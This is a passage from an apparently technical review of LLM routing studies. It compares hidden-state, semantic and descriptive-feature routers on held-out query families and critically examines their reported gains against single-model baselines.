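| Family Adaptation | 0.7006 | 0.7157 | 0.7603 | 0.7767 |
| ProxRouter, clustering version | 0.6764 | 0.6984 | 0.7483 | 0.7764 |
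| Ridge regression | 0.6796 | 0.6902 | 0.7674 | 0.7712 |
| Small neural networks | 0.6755 | 0.6918 | 0.7564 | 0.7667 |
| Avengers-Pro, another clustering router | 0.6662 | 0.6581 | 0.7439 | 0.7714 |

Using the hidden state helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Every router that used it beat the best single model on SPROUT (0.7575), and all but Avengers-Pro beat the best single model on RouterBench (0.6618). Family Adaptation with the hidden state had the highest score in the table on both collections.

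Torti and colleagues chose layer 21 after exploring RouterBench data, so that layer could have had an advantage on RouterBench. But nearest neighbours also beat the semantic version on both collections with each of the other 13 layers tested. The team used only one semantic encoder and one source of hidden states, so other pairs might behave differently.

Most of the gains come from a few families. For nearest neighbours, utility on GSM8K rose from 0.4125 to 0.5723, which accounts for almost nine tenths of the improvement on RouterBench. OpenHermes accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement on SPROUT. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in SPROUT, utility fell from 0.5500 to 0.5149. The published confidence intervals are narrow because there are tens of thousands of queries, but they treat the families as fixed. Because there are only 13 families, the intervals greatly understate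 the uncertainty about the gain on a new one.

Part of the gain also comes from avoiding a bad default. Selection among optimisers on drone problems similarly helped mainly because the usual default was a poor choice. A single model chosen with every family in the training data has a mean utility of 0.6994 on RouterBench and 0.7868 on SPROUT, on nearly the same mix of queries. Family Adaptation with the hidden state exceeds the RouterBench figure by 0.016, but no router tested on held-out families reaches the SPROUT figure. On SPROUT, using data from the missing family only to choose one model would therefore have given higher mean utility than any of these routers.

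### SharedTrunkNet

Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, had already built a more elaborate router on hidden states, called SharedTrunkNet. An open model processes the query, and a neural network uses its hidden states to estimate how likely each model in the pool is to answer correctly. The open model doesn't have to resemble the models in the pool, which can include closed models whose hidden states outsiders can't see. Varshney and colleagues compared six open models in this role for a pool of leading models, and the hidden states of Qwen3.5-122B gave the best predictions for every model in the pool.

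On familiar queries, SharedTrunkNet closed 46% of the gap between the best single model and the oracle in one pool, compared with 35% for the best semantic router tested. Its result is well above the plateau found in other studies. In another pool, where the models agreed more often, it closed only 17%.

Torti and colleagues retrained SharedTrunkNet to predict utility and tested it on held-out families, using the same reading model as for their own routers. It scored 0.6949 on RouterBench, lower than nearest neighbours with the hidden state, and 0.7829 on SPROUT, higher than either of their own methods. The choice of features evidently matters more than the complexity of the router, though the extra complexity helped on SPROUT.

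### Answer format, correctness and cost

Torti and colleagues then examined what the hidden state adds. They labelled each family as multiple-choice or free-form and counted how many of a held-out query's neighbours had the same format. With the semantic encoder, 76.4% of neighbours matched the query's format on RouterBench and 58.9% on SPROUT. With the hidden state, the shares were 99.9% and 90.2%, and the neighbours of GSM8K queries came mainly from programming tasks and open-ended questions instead of exam questions.

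If format is what matters, a simple filter should work as well as a new embedding. A router that kept the semantic encoder but allowed only neighbours with the same format as the query scored 0.6974 on RouterBench, recovering 92% of the hidden state's gain, but only 0.7584 on SPROUT, recovering 27%. The filter also changes which families are available. For a GSM8K problem, only two free-form families remain, with 505 queries between them. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of format from the effect of excluding MMLU. This may not matter in practice, because a user often knows whether a new task is multiple-choice and can apply the filter without extra work.

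They also tested whether the hidden state helped by predicting correctness or by predicting cost. They gave the nearest-neighbour router one type of estimate from the semantic encoder and the other from the hidden state.

| Correctness estimates | Cost estimates | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Semantic | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Hidden state | Semantic | 0.6754 | 0.7709 |
| Semantic | Hidden state | 0.6965 | 0.7560 |
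| Hidden state | Hidden state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

Better cost estimates alone provided 89% of the gain on RouterBench, as in the baker's problem, while better correctness estimates alone provided 89% on SPROUT. Using the hidden state reduced the squared error of the correctness estimates by 14% on RouterBench and 22% on SPROUT. It reduced the squared error of the cost estimates by 59% on RouterBench but increased it slightly on SPROUT.

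### When only the quality of the answer counts

The results for *λ* = 0 are the relevant ones for hedging against wrong answers. Torti and colleagues report that no router they evaluated beat the best single model in this case. The table gives average scores out of 100 on held-out families.

| Rule | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 79.21 | 84.45 |
| Nearest neighbours, semantic encoder | 79.00 | 80.35 |
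| Nearest neighbours, hidden state | 78.54 | 82.43 |
| Family Adaptation, hidden state | 79.21 | 81.63 |
| SharedTrunkNet | 79.16 | 82.12 |
| Highest-scoring router | 79.21 | 83.28 |
| Oracle | 91.89 | 97.66 |

On RouterBench, several routers exactly match the best single model's score, as they would if they always chose that model. On SPROUT, every router loses at least one point. A nearest-neighbour router using the semantic encoder closes 17% of the gap to the oracle on SPROUT for query families seen in training. On held-out families the figure is −31%, so the router does worse than the best single model.

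On SPROUT, the hidden state's better correctness estimates halve the loss of nearest neighbours from 4.1 points to 2.0. But better estimates on average are not enough to beat the strongest model, because the router has to find queries on which that model fails and a usually weaker one succeeds. Torti and colleagues add that some of these cases may depend on the particular answers recorded, since each model answered each query only once. Even a perfect reading of the query could not predict those cases.

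Routing is more useful when price matters. At *λ* = 50 on RouterBench, Family Adaptation with the hidden state has a utility of 0.7126, compared with 0.5445 for the best single model and 0.6537 for a single model chosen with every family in the training data. For RouterBench's unfamiliar queries, then, these routers save money by using a cheap model where it is good enough, but they don't give better answers than the strongest model.

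### From related subjects to unfamiliar exams

Varshney and colleagues also ran a milder test than leaving out a whole benchmark. It used only MMLU-Pro, whose questions all have the same format. They trained six routers to choose among nine models, using 4,722 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and tested them on 3,503 questions in the humanities and social sciences.

| Router | Trained on science and engineering only | Trained on the full mix | Loss (points) |
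|---|---|---|---|
| SharedTrunkNet | 88.15% | 88.90% | 0.74 |
| One network per model | 86.53% | 86.93% | 0.40 |
| One network for all models | 87.24% | 88.50% | 1.26 |
| Matrix factorisation | 81.87% | 85.98% | 4.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.36% | 85.78% | 0.43 |
| GraphRouter | 85.61% | 91.29% | 5.68 |

Two routers in Varshney and colleagues' table lost less than SharedTrunkNet, although the paper describes SharedTrunkNet's loss as the smallest. SharedTrunkNet did have the highest accuracy after the shift.

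These losses probably overstate the effect of the missing subjects. The full collection has 14,469 questions, and Varshney and colleagues describe keeping 15% of them, about 2,170, for testing. If the routers in the middle column trained on the other 85%, they had already seen at least 1,300 of the 3,503 test questions. GraphRouter's 91.29% may then partly reflect memorized questions, which would explain why its loss appears so large.

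The comparison also doesn't show whether routing was worthwhile, because it omits the best single model's accuracy on the humanities questions. A router can lose almost nothing after a shift because its routing added little before the shift, for instance if it nearly always picks the same strong model.

In a harder test, they trained the routers without any questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and then tested on those questions. SharedTrunkNet's accuracy was 11.43 points lower than when its training data included that exam. They also measured how often a router gave a higher estimate to a question that a model got right than to one the model got wrong, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SharedTrunkNet scored 0.64, so the hidden states it uses still contained some information about which questions a model would get right. The best semantic router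 scored 0.55, barely better than guessing.

### Describing what a query requires

In *SeLMRoute*, Perifanis, Pavlidis and Symeonidis (2026) tried features that people can read. A separate model answers 16 questions about each query, such as whether it requires mathematical calculation, how many reasoning steps it needs and how many constraints the answer must satisfy. SeLMRoute keeps the probability of "yes" for the eight yes-or-no questions and the probability of each of four levels for the other eight, which gives 40 numbers. A set of decision trees uses these numbers to predict each candidate model's score.

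A router may generalize to new kinds of query if different subjects make similar demands. For example, a programming task and a legal question may both require close attention to many constraints, so a router could apply what it learned from one to the other.

SeLMRoute, choosing among 20 small models, averaged 72.6% on familiar queries from 15 datasets, compared with 69.2% for the best single model. Perifanis and colleagues next held out one dataset at a time, and then one whole domain at a time (mathematics, code, logic, knowledge or questions about emotions). They compared SeLMRoute's features with three other kinds, using the same prediction method for all.

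| Features | Held-out datasets | Held-out domains |
|---|---|---|
| SeLMRoute's 40 probabilities | 67.02% | 65.66% |
| Semantic embedding | 67.29% | 67.31% |
| Word frequencies | 66.68% | 65.62% |
| Domain label only | 65.94% | 65.64% |

All of these are below the 69.2% that the best single model, Qwen3-8B, scored in the test on familiar queries. Perifanis and colleagues don't report a baseline chosen without the held-out data. If Qwen3-8B is still the best choice whichever dataset is left out, its average over the 15 datasets stays at 69.2%, and routing scores about two to three points lower. If another model sometimes looks better on the remaining datasets, the baseline would be different and probably lower.

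The last row is a control, because when a domain is missing from training, its label is new to the router and the same for every test query, so the router has to send the whole domain to one model. SeLMRoute's detailed description of each query did no better than this. Perifanis and colleagues explain that the description may still be accurate, but the router has no record of how the models behave on queries with those requirements. The semantic embedding did 1.65 points better, though it is harder to interpret.

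### Comparing the tests by severity

The tests differ in their baselines and in how unfamiliar the queries are. The next table covers only accuracy or average score, with no penalty for cost.

| What the training data lacked | Change in points | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social sciences within MMLU-Pro | −0.4 to −5.7 | The same router trained on the full mix |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −11.4 (SharedTrunkNet) | The same router trained with that exam included |
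| One family of RouterBench | 0 to −0.7 | Best single model on the other families |
| One family of SPROUT | −1.2 to −5.6 | Best single model on the other families |
| One of 15 datasets | −1.9 to −3.3 | Best single model on familiar queries |
| One of five domains | −1.9 to −3.8 | Best single model on familiar queries |

The first two rows measure how much missing training data hurts a router, and the others measure whether a router is worth using at all. A router can show a small loss in either of the first two rows and still never have been worth using. Between those two rows, the loss is larger on the less familiar exam, as expected. In the other rows, the collection matters as much as how severe the shift appears. The semantic embedding does equally well on held-out datasets and held-out domains, while holding out a benchmark hurts performance far more on SPROUT than on RouterBench.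 How different a new task looks is therefore a poor predictor of how much accuracy routing will lose on it.

### Turning away uncertain queries

A router that could detect its own bad choices could fall back on a default model. Perifanis and colleagues tested whether such choices can be detected. They measured the uncertainty of the 16 answers to each query and rejected queries whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold set on familiar data. On familiar queries, this uncertainty identified poor routing decisions slightly better than the router's margin between its top choices did.

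The threshold hardly helped on held-out domains. The router rejected about 3% of the queries, and its accuracy on the rest was 65.38%, compared with 65.32% when it accepted them all. The features can describe an unfamiliar mathematics problem with high confidence, as requiring exact calculation and many steps of reasoning, but that confidence doesn't show whether the router was trained on any model's attempts at similar problems.
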